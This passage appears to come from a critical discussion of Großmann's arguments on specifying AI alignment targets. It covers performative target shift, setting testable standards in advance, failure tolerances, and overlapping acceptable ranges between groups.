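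Großmann calls this last effect *performative target shift*. Suppose readers whose stories have a share q of adult characters want a share of 0.2 + 0.75q. When a model writes 60% adults, readers want 65%. If developers train it to write 65%, readers come to want about 69%, and repeated training eventually leads to 80%. The final policy matches what readers want, but its stories helped form that preference. If readers simply came to want whatever they were given, every policy would match the target perfectly, and the divergence couldn't help developers choose between policies.

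The argument is strong against a single distribution meant to represent human values for all time, but weaker against specification in general. Changing values are a reason to revise a target regularly, and a conflict between two targets does not show that both are useless. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow objectives, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, and that inconsistent values don't prevent people from building useful systems.

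But another part of his argument requires specification. He objects to calling an AI system misaligned just because it led to harm, since people can describe almost any harm as "unintended" afterwards. He says they need to set the standard in advance to make alignment testable. A company that wrote down "60% to 95% short answers" in March could check in June whether its chatbot complied, even if it then decided to change the range.

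Limits don't avoid his three problems, because people can disagree about a verifier or a threshold too. He also objects to tolerances, because even a very low failure rate leads to many failures across millions of uses, and a single failure may spread if AI systems can copy themselves. This is a serious objection to a 0.1% tolerance for dangerous actions, but less so for the length of answers or the ages of characters, where an occasional failure does little harm.

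Limits make some disagreements easier to handle. If one group accepts 60% to 95% short answers and another accepts 50% to 80%, any share from 60% to 80% satisfies both, even if their ideal shares differ. If the second group accepts only 30% to 50%, no single share satisfies both, and the developer must decide whose range to use or offer the groups different defaults. Großmann discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to settle such conflicts with principles that come from a fair process. He replies that someone must define a fair process. That choice is also contested, but people can make it without first agreeing on a percentage.
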